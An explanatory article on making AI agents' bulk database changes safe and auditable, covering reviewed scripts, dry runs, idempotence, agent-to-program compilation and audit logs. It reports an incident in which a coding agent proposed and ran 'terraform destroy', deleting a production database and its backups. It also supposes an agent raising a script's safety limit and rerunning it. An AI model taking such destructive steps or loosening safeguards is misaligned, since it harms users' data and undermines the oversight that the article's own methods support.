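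The researchers then used a language model to trace each discrepancy to its cause, and a second one to audit the explanations. Most errors came from papers that didn't fully describe what their code did, and fewer from agents that misread or ignored the description. This split is tentative because models identified the causes, but ordinary instructions can be incomplete in the same way. For example, "unused for two years" leaves unclear whether a purchase without a login counts as use. If a second agent works from the manager's instruction alone and selects 380 accounts, the accounts that appear on only one of the two lists may reveal a question the manager never answered.

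### Code that runs, repeats and is right

Suppose customers can also log in through a mobile app, and the database keeps those logins in a separate table that the agent's script doesn't read. The script runs on a clean machine and selects the same 412 accounts each time, but some of those customers use the app every day.

Rerunning the script would repeat this mistake, and a second agent that wrote its own query might make the same assumption. Kohler and colleagues describe a further check on the same data, testing whether the result holds under other reasonable choices in the analysis. Counting any customer activity, rather than website logins alone, would probably cut the list sharply and prompt someone to ask why. But if every variation left out the app, the list could stay the same and still be wrong. Someone who knows how customers use the service still has to look at the query, or at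 a sample of the accounts it selects.

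## Repeatable scripts in place of one-off actions

An agent can close 412 accounts with 412 separate tool calls. For each call, the model copies an account number from an earlier result into a new command, and it may copy one wrongly. If each command has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 412 are right is only about 66% (0.999^412). If the run stops after 200 calls, someone has to work out which accounts are already closed. Nobody can approve the commands in advance, because the model writes each one just before running it.

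The agent could instead write a script that finds the accounts and closes them. A colleague reads the script, and the harness runs it once she approves it. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter on how the company runs its data centres, argues that people, too, make mistakes when they perform the same action hundreds of times. It describes consistency as in many ways the main value of automation for well-defined procedures.

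A single database command typed into the live system would also avoid the copying errors, but nobody would see the list of accounts before it ran, and it would overwrite the old values.

### A script for the dormant accounts

This version is for SQLite, a small database system:

```python
import argparse, csv, sqlite3, sys
from datetime import date

p = argparse.ArgumentParser()
p.add_argument("--db", required=True)
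p.add_argument("--cutoff", type=date.fromisoformat, required=True)
p.add_argument("--min", type=int, default=0)
p.add_argument("--max", type=int, default=0)
p.add_argument("--undo-file", default="undo.csv")
p.add_argument("--apply", action="store_true")
a = p.parse_args()

db = sqlite3.connect(a.db, isolation_level=None)
db.execute("BEGIN IMMEDIATE")        # block other writers until the end
rows = db.execute(
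    "SELECT id, status, last_login FROM accounts "
    "WHERE status <> 'inactive' AND last_login < ? ORDER BY id",
    (a.cutoff.isoformat(),)).fetchall()
undated = db.execute(
    "SELECT id FROM accounts "
    "WHERE status <> 'inactive' AND last_login IS NULL").fetchall()

for r in rows:
    print("deactivate", *r)
for r in undated:
    print("no login date, unchanged", *r)
print(len(rows), "to deactivate,", len(undated), "without a login date")

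if not a.apply or not rows:
    sys.exit()                       # dry run, or nothing left to do
if not a.min <= len(rows) <= a.max:
    sys.exit("Stopped: count outside the stated range")

with open(a.undo_file, "x", newline="") as f:    # "x": never overwrite
    csv.writer(f).writerows(rows)
db.executemany("UPDATE accounts SET status = 'inactive' WHERE id = ?",
               [(r[0],) for r in rows])
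db.execute("COMMIT")
```

The colleague first runs it without `--apply`:

```
python deactivate.py --db customers.db --cutoff 2024-10-01
```

This is a dry run, which reports what would change without changing anything. It lists the 412 accounts, followed by 37 that have no login date. In SQL, comparing an empty field with a date gives neither true nor false, so a query for old logins silently skips these accounts. The manager's instruction didn't cover them. Some may belong to customers who signed up last week, and others may have come from an older system that didn't store logins. The script leaves all 37 alone until she decides what to do with them.

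Guessing what an empty value means can do serious damage. Google once set up a large storage cluster so that it didn't use the first disk in each machine. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that the machine had no storage configured and wiped every machine in the cluster. Google still had the data only because it kept live copies elsewhere.

The cut-off date is a parameter, so the colleague can use the same date tomorrow instead of counting back from a new day. A fixed date also makes the list easier to predict, because new logins can only remove accounts from it. The count should not rise unless someone imports old accounts or reopens closed ones.

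The colleague can therefore set the upper limit at 412 and allow for a few customers who log in before the real run:

```
python deactivate.py --db customers.db --cutoff 2024-10-01 --min 390 --max 412 --apply
```

If she mistypes the year as 2026, the script finds thousands of accounts and stops. If she forgets to state a range, the upper limit defaults to 0 and the script also stops. A bad query could still select 412 of the wrong accounts, which the range wouldn't catch, so she also has to read the list.

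Before changing anything, the script saves each account's number, old status and last login to a file. Some accounts may have been "suspended" or "trial" rather than "active", so setting them all to "active" would not restore their old statuses. The database then makes all the changes together or none of them, so an interruption can't leave 200 accounts closed and 212 open.

To undo the work, a second script reads the file and runs this for each account:

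```
UPDATE accounts SET status = ? WHERE id = ? AND status = 'inactive'
```

The last condition protects accounts whose status someone has changed since the run, but it doesn't account for later decisions that left the status unchanged. If a customer has since asked the company to keep her account closed, her status is still "inactive", so the undo script restores the saved value and reopens her account.

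### Running a script twice

If the colleague runs the script again with the same cut-off date, it finds nothing to deactivate and exits. The script is idempotent, meaning that running it several times leaves the same final state as running it once. Setting a status to "inactive" is idempotent, while subtracting £10 from a balance is not. Idempotence is most useful after a crash, when nobody knows how far the script got and the simplest response is to run it again.

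Google relied on this when it had to bring five new clusters of machines into service in a week. Engineers had already written tests that found configuration errors, and they paired each test with a script that fixed the error. Because the fixes were supposed to be idempotent, teams could run them every 15 minutes without fear of damage. Google now calls the approach "deeply flawed". Delays between test and fix made some tests fail at random, which could trigger unnecessary fixes. Not every fix was idempotent, so an unnecessary one could leave a cluster in an inconsistent state.

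Even an idempotent script isn't always safe to repeat. Suppose a script closes accounts whose last login was before a cut-off date. After the first run, a customer phones and a member of staff reactivates her account, but she doesn't log in. A second run would close the account again because her last login is still before the cut-off date. Whoever reruns the script could prevent this by restricting the second run to accounts that the first one missed.

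Scripts that send messages or payments are harder to make safe to rerun. If the script also e-mailed each customer, running it twice would send two e-mails. It could record each e-mail after sending it and skip those customers next time, but if it crashed between sending and recording, that customer would get a second copy. If it recorded the e-mail before sending it, a crash could mean that the customer got none. Many payment services solve this by having the caller attach a unique key to each payment and ignoring a second request with the same key. Neither the script's record nor the key can take back a message that has already been sent.

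### Dry runs and plans

The account script uses the same query for the dry run and the real run, so both select the same accounts unless the data changes between them. If a dry run has its own code, it can list different accounts from the ones the real run changes. Any dry run also shows only the effects that the script itself produces. If the database automatically e-mails customers when their status changes, the dry run lists the 412 accounts but not the e-mails.

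Tools for managing servers and networks have made the dry run the first step of a standard procedure that engineers call plan and apply. In Terraform, a widely used tool, an engineer describes the servers and databases that should exist. Terraform records what it has already built in a state file. The `plan` command compares the description with the state file and the real systems and lists what it would create, change or delete. The `apply` command makes those changes.

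The plan is accurate only if the state file is. freeCodeCamp, a programming education site, gives an example in which two engineers apply changes at once and the state file loses its entry for part of a network. The next plan then includes building that part again. Locking the state file prevents this by making the second engineer wait. An apply can also stop halfway, for instance when an automated job reaches its time limit. Unlike the database update, it doesn't undo the changes it has already made.

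*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who writes the newsletter alexeyondata, lost a production database this way in February 2026. He was using Claude Code to add a website to the Terraform setup that already ran his online course platform, against the agent's advice to keep them separate. He let the agent run both plan and apply. The state file was still on his old computer, so the plan listed all the existing infrastructure as new resources to create. The long list made him suspicious, and he cancelled the apply partway through.

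Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old Terraform files to his new machine. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the real course platform. It then stopped deleting duplicates individually and said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't intervene. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of student work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, restored the data a day later from a copy he couldn't see.

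Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake caused the duplicates, but the deletion also required a different state file and a switch from deleting items individually to running one command that deleted everything listed in the file. Anyone who read a fresh plan just before the deletion would have seen the database listed. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

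The system can change between the time a reviewer approves a plan and the time it is applied. Terraform can save a plan and will reject it later if the state file has changed, but this doesn't catch manual changes made outside Terraform. For the accounts, the safest method is to save the list from the dry run and close only accounts that are on the approved list and still meet the condition. This prevents the script from closing the account of a customer who has logged in since the review, or an account that nobody reviewed.

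### Turning an agent's run into a program

Several research systems now produce such programs from agents' work or from descriptions of a task. They differ mainly in how they decide which values should vary.

*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, which is for tasks that recur on a schedule, such as logging the weather every half hour. A model does the task once while the engine records each tool call and its result. The engine then searches the text that the model wrote to files for pieces that match the time or an earlier result, and replaces them with placeholders. It starts with the longest match, so it replaces "Beijing, sunny, 25C" as a whole before it looks for "Beijing". On later runs, the engine repeats the same calls in the same order and fills the placeholders with fresh values, without using a model.

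In *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a program from a recorded run and a template of the request, such as "if {metric} is more than {threshold} lower than {date}, make a plot". The blanks in the template become the program's parameters. Where the task needs judgement, the program calls a model at a fixed point and accepts only an answer of a stated type, such as yes or no.

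A recording of the account task contains the date 2024-10-01, but nothing in it shows whether the manager meant that date or "two years before today". In tests by Sabouri and colleagues, programs written from a run alone worked on the original case but failed on some new ones, while those written from the template alone worked on all of them. Adding the run to the template mainly reduced the number of model calls, from 1.8 to 1.5 per execution.

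In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a person specifies the inputs and rules in a structured file. A model then writes a function of 20 to 50 lines that fits into code the developers have already tested. The result has to pass checks for security, syntax, execution and correct answers before anyone uses it. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) applies the idea to websites. A model reads a simplified version of a page and writes a complete plan of clicks, form entries and loops, with the form values supplied from outside the plan. A person reviews the plan, and ordinary software carries it out.

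The developers of each system tested it themselves:

| System | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 100 replays of one task | An agent doing a three-step weather task | Same tool sequence every time; 0.90 seconds against 7.82 on the weather task |
| FlashScript | 120 data analysis tasks, three runs each | Claude Haiku 4.5 with written instructions for each type of task | All three runs correct on 100% of tasks, against 96% |
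| Compiled AI | 400 tasks of choosing a function and its inputs | Claude Opus 4.5, called for every request | 384 tasks completed; 9,600 tokens once, against 552 per request |
| Compiled AI with model calls | 5,680 invoices | Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 80.0% of key fields correct for both |
| Agentic Compilation | 110 attempts on three kinds of web task | None measured | 101 usable plans, of which 95% to 98% ran correctly |

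These tests are small and don't fully support some of the headline claims. The full title of *Good to Go* claims 99% success, but Wang and colleagues report no measured success rate. They assume that every replay succeeds after a good first run. They also calculated the token savings rather than measuring them over a month. Chundru reports a saving from $150 to under 10 cents for 500 executions, but the $150 is an estimate of the agent's cost. It is based on 2,500 model calls of 20,000 tokens each, which implies a price of about $3 per million tokens. He tested the system on private company pages, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

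FlashScript has the best comparison of programs and instructions, because the same stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote both. The programs' advantage grew on longer tasks. When Sabouri and colleagues combined up to ten requests into one, the agent with instructions got about 23% right and the programs got them all right. But the coding agent had turned every judgement about the data into a fixed rule, so the test gives little evidence about tasks such as reading customers' support notes.

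Rules couldn't replace judgement in reading the invoices. A version of Compiled AI that used only fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right. Once the program could call a model to read each field, it did as well as the model working alone.

### When conditions change

A script that was correct when written can become wrong as the systems it manages change. Google found that its automation became outdated as those systems received more than a thousand changes a day, especially once different people ran the scripts and the services.

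The four systems respond to change differently. If a step fails during a replay, LOOP logs the error and tries again at the next scheduled time. LOOP doesn't check outputs, so if a tool returns wrong data without an error, it uses the data. Agentic Compilation stops when a button or field is missing, and a person can correct the plan. Chundru also describes having a model find the replacement, but his experiments don't measure how well this works. A missing button is easy to detect, but if the website keeps the button and changes what it does, the plan continues.

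Compiled AI can send unusual values to a person. In its example of approving a medical treatment, the program requests human review if a blood test result is outside the plausible range, but a wrong result within that range doesn't trigger a review. FlashScript reuses values from earlier runs if a condition holds, and calls a model if it doesn't. For instance, it stores which sheet of a workbook "LA" refers to, and calls a model only for a name that isn't on its list.

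It is hard to decide how strict the test for sending an input back to a model should be. *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's recorded answers into a program and sends unfamiliar inputs back to a model. The researchers tested it on 300 invented support tickets, with new kinds of ticket appearing at three points. With a loose test of familiarity, the program answered 272 tickets itself, and 133 of those answers (48.9%) were wrong according to the labels the researchers had assigned. It raised no alarm, and it labelled security problems as ordinary bugs 32 times. A stricter test reduced the error rate to 28.4%, but the run cost about four times as much.

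The familiarity test doesn't explain all of these errors, because turning an agent's work into a program preserves the agent's mistakes as well as its skills. In a third setup, which used the original agent for unfamiliar tickets, 53.8% of the program's answers still differed from the assigned labels. The agent had only ever used three of the six labels, and the program did the same.

### A wrong script at scale

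The main argument for scripts is that one review can cover many executions. A reviewer who has checked the account script this year can reuse that review next year, which she couldn't do if a model wrote 412 new commands each time. But an error in the script also affects every account it processes.

In April 2022 the software company Atlassian used a script to remove an old app from its customers' sites. According to Atlassian's review of the incident (2022), colleagues had checked the script, engineers had tested it, and it had worked correctly on 30 live sites. Then one team gave another the identification numbers of whole customer sites instead of those of the app. The deletion service accepted both kinds without a warning. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get them back.

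The reviewers had checked which service the script called and how, but not the numbers passed to it. The test couldn't reveal the mistake either, because those numbers didn't exist in the test system. So one review covers many executions only if someone also checks the parameters each time. A dry run on the live data helps if it shows what each number refers to. Someone would probably have noticed "delete entire site" listed 883 times, but might have missed the mistake in a list of bare numbers.

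The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, and the script ran for another fifteen minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alert because the script deleted the sites through a normal procedure. Deleting ten sites and then waiting an hour would have limited the damage. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a similar incident at Google. An engineer tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure, but a faulty query sent every machine in Google's content delivery network. A limit on the number of machines, like the limit in the account script, would have stopped it.

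Making deletions recoverable adds further protection. In an earlier statement quoted by TechRadar (2022), Atlassian explained that the script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently, and that staff had run it in the wrong mode. Atlassian later worked on delaying site deletions, and it reported that November that it had cut the number of services able to delete data. The account script could similarly deactivate accounts at first and delete nothing until customers have had time to complain.

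A script can also apply one case's shortcut to every other case. In the FlashScript tests, one type of request asked the agent to compare percentage growth. In the run used as the model for later ones, the agent compared totals instead and happened to get the right answer. The written instructions kept this shortcut, and accuracy on that type of request fell to 67%, compared with 87% when the agent had no instructions. The coding agent noticed and corrected the shortcut while planning the FlashScript program. A reviewer should therefore test a script on at least one case where a likely shortcut would give a wrong answer.

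### When to require a script

Some work can't start with a script. If the manager asks why 37 accounts have no login date, the agent has to look at a few, form a guess and check it, and each query depends on the last answer. Trooskens and colleagues recommend ordinary agents for tasks whose steps only become clear along the way. The agent can explore freely if it has read-only access to the data. Once it knows what to change, it can write the change as a script.

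For small tasks, a script may take more work to create than it saves. Trooskens and colleagues calculate the break-even point by dividing the tokens used up front by the tokens saved per request. For their function-calling tasks, this is 9,600 ÷ 552, or about 17 requests. The calculation leaves out the hours people spend writing specifications and reviewing code, which probably cost more than the tokens. Max Luebbe, a Google engineer quoted by TechTarget, applies the same reasoning to people's time. His team leaves some steps manual when doing them by hand is faster than automating them.

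A similar calculation applies to the account closures. If checking one closure by hand takes a minute, checking 412 takes almost seven hours. If reading the script and the dry run takes an hour, the script saves time on its first use. A script for a single account saves time only if the same request comes in every week.

A reasonable rule is to require a script when an agent will change more records than a person will check one by one, or when someone will probably need to repeat the change. Reading data and making a single reversible change don't need one. A single large payment can't be reversed, but a script adds little, so a person should approve the exact amount and recipient instead.

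A script can still work when the task needs judgement. If the manager wants to keep accounts open for customers who plan to return, the model can read the support notes and write a file of accounts to exempt, with a reason for each. She corrects the file, and the script takes it as another parameter. Anyone with the corrected file can then repeat this year's closures exactly.

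## What a record of an agent's work must contain

When a customer complains that the company closed her account although she logged in last month, the database shows only her current status, "inactive". The auditor has to rely on what the harness wrote down during the run. Suppose the agent wrote the deactivation script, a colleague approved it, and the harness ran it at 14:02 on 1 October 2026. A good log would contain two entries for that one tool call:

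```
entry         7   (before the action)
time          2026-10-01 14:02:07
run, step     run 31, step 4, attempt 1
instruction   "Deactivate every account unused for two years"
              operations manager, 13:40
model         requested: example-model
              reported:  example-model-2026-08-14
context       file 31-04, everything the model saw before this call
tool          run_script
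arguments     deactivate.py, version 3f9c, --db customers.db
              --cutoff 2024-10-01 --min 390 --max 412 --apply
permission    write access to customers.db, for this run only
approval      colleague, 13:58, for script version 3f9c
              and the dry-run list of 412 accounts

entry         8   (after the action)
time          2026-10-01 14:02:10
run, step     run 31, step 4, attempt 1
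returned      exit code 0
              "412 to deactivate, 37 without a login date"
state before  undo.csv, 412 accounts with old status and last login
state after   separate query: 412 of these accounts inactive
error         none
```

The log keeps the manager's instruction in her own words. From the agent's summary alone, the auditor couldn't tell whether "unused" was her word or the agent's. The arguments include the script's version, because the name `deactivate.py` alone doesn't show which code ran.

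The record should have separate fields for permission and approval. Permission is what the system lets the agent do, and approval is a person's decision about a particular change. Here the agent had permission to write to all 12,000 accounts but approval to close only 412.

The entry has two model names because a provider may use one general name for successive versions of a model. The reported name is the provider's own claim, so the auditor can't fully rely on it, but a change in it helps show when the provider switched versions.

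The context is everything the model received before it made the call, including earlier tool results, the harness's standing instructions and any memories (notes saved from past conversations). Users often can't see all of this, yet it can change what the agent does. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, giving them the same ten search results for each question. Some trials added a hidden one-sentence memory, such as a note that the user liked to read a certain publisher. The publisher note raised the share of answers that cited that publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect. A log of only the questions and answers would not have shown that a memory caused the increase.

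### Writing an entry before the action

If the harness logged the call only after it finished, a harness crash during the update could leave 412 newly closed accounts in the database with no record of them in the log. Entry 7 shows the auditor that the agent attempted the change and that the outcome is unknown, so he checks the database. For the same reason, many databases write each change to a log before applying it.

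This works only if the harness blocks the action when it can't save the first entry, for example because the disk is full. A logging failure can therefore stop the agent. The delay does little harm if the agent is closing dormant accounts, but if it is keeping an important service running, a delay could be worse than a gap in the log.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable component that writes a log entry before an action, after it, and when it fails. Developers attach the component to a tool with one line of code. The sample entries contain the time, session, function name and stage, but not the arguments, although recording arguments is one of the design's stated goals. Yu also recommends running security checks before the logging code. In that order, the log would omit any call that a check blocks, unless the check writes its own entry.

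### Why a tool's message doesn't prove the change

The script prints "412 to deactivate" before it changes any account. A dry run prints the same line and returns the same exit code, 0, and a run on a test copy of the database would also print that line. The message therefore doesn't show that any customer lost access.

Other tools have similar gaps. A web service may return "accepted" when it has only queued the request, and a mail server may accept a message that it later fails to deliver.

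The harness therefore has to check the result separately. In the example, it opens a read-only connection to the live database and looks up the 412 accounts. If the update failed on thirty of them, entry 8 shows 382 inactive accounts, whatever the script printed. The old values come from the undo file, which the script writes while it blocks other changes. If the harness had instead queried the accounts a few seconds earlier, it could have missed a login before the update. The undo file is still the script's own output, so the auditor may want to compare it with the previous night's backup.

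A check like this finds only the effects someone thought to look for. A query on the accounts table, like the dry run, won't reveal e-mails that the database sends automatically.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues approach the contents of a record by asking what an auditor has to conclude. A full verdict identifies an action and its context, states whether it complied with a rule, names who was responsible and describes how well protected the evidence is. Each part of the verdict depends on one condition, and each condition has two measures:

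| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; average share of the necessary fields kept for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; number of steps, or length of time, in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle; time from a violation until the record can establish it |
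| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started them; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Level of protection, from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify the record |

Two measures of a log's completeness can differ widely. If a log lists all four of a run's tool calls but keeps only two of the eight fields needed for each, it includes 100% of the actions but only 25% of the necessary detail. A log that covers nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand, depending on the length of the missing phase.

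The phases of an agent's work include retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Suppose a script stopped because it found 415 accounts, more than its limit of 412, and the agent raised the limit to 500 and ran it again. A log of only the successful calls would show an ordinary run with a limit of 500. An auditor needs a record of the failed attempt to see that the agent loosened a safeguard.

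The phase measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody logged. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem. The harness can reduce the ambiguity by writing "no approval requested" rather than leaving the approval field empty.

### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Suppose the company requires prior approval for every deactivation, but its log has no approval field. The log would be the same whether the colleague approved the change at 13:58 or nobody approved it, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the company followed its rule. Adding a separate entry for each of the 412 accounts wouldn't help, because those entries wouldn't record approval either.

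Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each rule requires certain fields, and if one of them is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the record can't show whether the agent complied. The proof takes a few lines, because their definition of a decidable rule already requires the record to contain all of the rule's fields. They say the result is not deep, but it means the company should list its rules before it designs the log, because nobody can later recover a field that left no trace.

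The definition is slightly too strict. If one rule requires approval for deactivations and also forbids them outside office hours, a deactivation at 03:00 breaks that rule with or without approval, so the log can show the violation without an approval field. Treating the two requirements as separate rules avoids the problem.

If an approval field contains only "yes", the auditor can't tell whether the colleague approved before 14:02, or whether she saw this list or an earlier one. The auditor may still be able to check whether a rule was followed by looking beyond the harness's log, for example at an e-mail the colleague also sent.

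The result covers only rules that a program can check from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues note that checking a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, for example, usually requires judgement about the text.

### Are all five conditions necessary?

Nian and colleagues claim that a verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy unless all five conditions are met. This follows almost directly from their definition of a verdict, which has one part for each condition. In practice, auditors often need less than a full verdict.

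The customer can prove her case with a single entry, even if the rest of the log is missing. If the entry shows that her last login was on 3 September 2026 and the cut-off date was 1 October 2024, the agent closed an account it should have kept. But to establish that the agent did nothing wrong, the auditor needs a record of every relevant action, because a violation could be in any gap.

The company can reopen the customer's account before it knows who was responsible. It needs to know that later, to correct the instruction or decide who pays compensation. Even an unprotected log can support a sound conclusion if it matches the database's own log and her e-mails.

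The formal definition is more flexible than the claim, because each organisation sets its own minimum score for seven of the ten measures. An organisation could set the minimum level of protection at "none" and still call its system auditable. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no tested guidance on choosing these minimums.

The list may also be too short. None of the ten measures shows whether an outside auditor can obtain the record, and a company with a perfect log could refuse to hand it over. Nian and colleagues have not formally proved that the five conditions are complete, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system using all five. For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist for designing logs than as a test that every audit must pass.

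### How existing projects compare

Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) to show how far current agents are from meeting these conditions. Their tool, Agent Audit, reads code without running it. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept the model's output without checking it.

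As Nian and colleagues point out, the scan measures security and is only indirect evidence about auditability. A harness can accurately log a dangerous command that it should have rejected, so their claim that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions is too strong. Unchecked inputs threaten the records more directly when a command could alter the log.

The count of 617 findings is also uncertain, since only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence category. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it automatically classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plug-ins, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects, but the result is still a reason not to treat all 617 findings as confirmed faults.

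Yu looked for logging in one agent framework, ZeroClaw, by searching about 136,000 lines of code for typical patterns. He found that 68 of the 200 files wrote log messages directly, bypassing the framework's shared component for reporting events. Seventeen files dealt with human approval, but only one of them was in the approvals module. The framework had no structured trail of the agent's actions. One project is weak evidence about other frameworks, but scattered code like this makes omissions likely. A harness that sends every tool call through a single point can log them all there.

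### What TRACE and the common formats record

Hagar's experiment used TRACE, a system he built for studying how an agent's surroundings affect its behaviour. It runs on an open-source harness called Pi, and he fixed the version so that updates couldn't change the results. Each run starts in a new temporary folder. TRACE saves the complete context before each model call, and also the exact request that the harness sends to the provider. It logs every tool description, every tool call, and how each memory was chosen, worded and inserted. The agent can't see the logging code.

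Hagar also records changes to files in the agent's folder, separately from the tool calls. Reviewers can therefore see when an agent claims to have saved a report but the folder is unchanged. This record would not include changes to a company's remote database. His list of logged data also leaves out approvals and permissions, which a business needs more than an experiment does.

Most companies would rather use a common format for these records than design their own. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines standard ways for software to report what it is doing. It calls the record of one timed operation a span. Its conventions for generative AI specify which fields a span should have. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name and version, the model requested and the model reported. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*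 covers individual tool calls.

| Part of the log entry | TRACE | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and context | Always | Only if the developer switches it on |
| Model requested and reported | Both | Both, where available |
| Tool name | Yes | Yes |
| Tool arguments | Yes | Only if the developer switches it on |
| State before and after | File changes in the agent's folder | No field for tool calls |
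| Permission and approval | Not listed | No field for tool calls |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the log of the account run would show that the agent called `run_script` and how long it took, but not the cut-off date or the accounts. A company can turn on logging of arguments and results and add its own fields for approvals, but another company's software may not be able to interpret those extra fields. The AI company TinyFish criticises the agent fields for identifying which software ran but not who authorised it.

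The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. Version 1.42 moved them to a separate repository, where they still have the status "Development", according to the software company TrueFoundry. OpenTelemetry advises existing tools not to switch to new versions by default, so two logs from the same company may use different names for the same field. Each log should therefore include the version it follows.

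In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published a more general model called PROV, which describes provenance using entities, activities and agents. An agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In the account example, the script and the list of accounts are entities, and running the script is an activity. A PROV record can show that this activity used the list and produced the undo file, and that the AI agent acted on the manager's behalf.

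These links show which earlier result each step relied on, whereas an ordinary log shows only the order of steps. However, PROV is only a vocabulary. It can describe an approval as another activity but doesn't require anyone to record one, so a valid PROV record can still fail to show whether the approval rule was followed.

### Personal data, secrets and volume

A complete record contains copies of whatever the agent read. If an agent looking for dormant accounts fetches all 12,000 customer accounts with names and e-mail addresses, the record becomes a second copy of that data, possibly in a system that more employees can open. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* recommends collecting only what serves a purpose. The simplest way to do this is to limit what the agent reads, in this case to account numbers, statuses and login dates, which are enough to find dormant accounts.

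Passwords can also end up in the log. If the agent opens a settings file that contains the database password, the password enters the context and is logged with it, so anyone who can read the log can use the password. The harness should give credentials directly to the tools and log only the credentials' names. It should also remove secrets before it writes an entry, because they are harder to remove later from a log that is protected against editing.

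A record that saves the full context of every model call grows quickly, because each call normally includes the conversation so far. If a run has 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the record holds 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, or about 10 megabytes of text at four bytes per token. If the harness instead saves each new piece once and refers back to it, the record holds 100,000 tokens, or about 0.4 megabytes, and the auditor can still rebuild every context.

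Operators often save space by keeping only a sample of their traces. This is fine for measuring speed but not for investigating complaints. If a company keeps a random 10% of runs, it has a 90% chance of having discarded the run that closed a particular customer's account. Shortening long fields is also risky because it could cut off part of a list of accounts.

Logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a tool by members of their group that checks and logs each tool call before it runs. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

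### Redaction and hashing

Redacting sensitive values from a record can also remove the evidence needed to check whether the agent followed a rule. OpenTelemetry suggests shortening dates to the month or the year. If an agent closes accounts based on whether the last login was before 1 October 2024, the month of the last login is enough to check its decision, but the year isn't enough for a customer who last logged in during 2024. With a cut-off of 15 October, even the month wouldn't be enough for a last login in October 2024. Removing the approver's name protects an employee's privacy but prevents the auditor from checking that a manager approved the change.

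The harness can also log a hash in place of a sensitive value. The same value always gives the same hash, so, as the monitoring company Honeycomb notes, the auditor can still link entries about the same customer. There is no direct way to calculate the original value from the hash, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. If account numbers run from 1 to 12,000, two lines of Python are enough to build a table of every possible answer:

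```python
from hashlib import sha256
table = {sha256(str(n).encode()).hexdigest(): n for n in range(1, 12001)}
```

Looking up a hash in this table gives the account number. A stronger hash function doesn't help, because there are still few possible values. Login dates are just as easy to guess, and so are e-mail addresses for anyone who has a mailing list. Long text can be guessed too, if it follows a fixed template and only the account number varies.

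A keyed hash combines the value with a secret key before hashing it. Someone without the key can't build the table, but entries about the same customer still match. Anyone who has the key can test guesses, so the company should store the key separately from the log and limit who can use it.

A hash cannot replace data that the auditor may need to read. OpenTelemetry recommends that large or sensitive systems store such content separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference in the log. The company could keep full details of every action that changes an account, but only the query and the number of rows for routine reads. But if the model reads support notes to decide which accounts to close, the company has to keep the notes as the model saw them, because staff may edit the originals before anyone complains.

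## Replaying a past run from its record

If the manager gives the agent the same instruction next month, she gets a new run, because the model and the data may both have changed. But if the record contains every answer the model and the tools returned on 1 October, a colleague can replay the original run. The harness executes again, using the stored answers in place of calls to the model and the tools.

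Record and replay is older than AI agents. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) traces it to tools that record an ordinary program's execution and later repeat it faithfully. The paper uses the term more loosely for its own agent system, which generalises from recorded runs and doesn't try to repeat any of them exactly.

### Storing an answer at every boundary

A boundary is a point where something unpredictable enters the program, such as a model's answer, a tool's result, the time or a random number. Between boundaries, the harness is ordinary software that does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs, so it is enough to record the boundaries. In this Python sketch, an agent lists dormant accounts without changing them:

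```python
def cross(name, request, live):
    if recording:
        answer = live(request)
        record.append([name, request, answer])
        return answer
    if not record or record[0][:2] != [name, request]:
        sys.exit(f"No stored answer: {name} {request}")
    return record.pop(0)[2]

today = cross("clock", {}, read_clock)
call = cross("model", {"task": task, "today": today}, ask_model)
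accounts = cross("tool", call, run_tool)
print(len(accounts), "accounts to review")
```

The function `cross` handles every boundary. When recording, it gets a live answer and saves it with the boundary's name and the request. When replaying, it returns the next saved answer if the name and the request match. On 1 October 2026, the three steps left this record:

| Step | Boundary | Request | Stored answer |
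|---|---|---|---|
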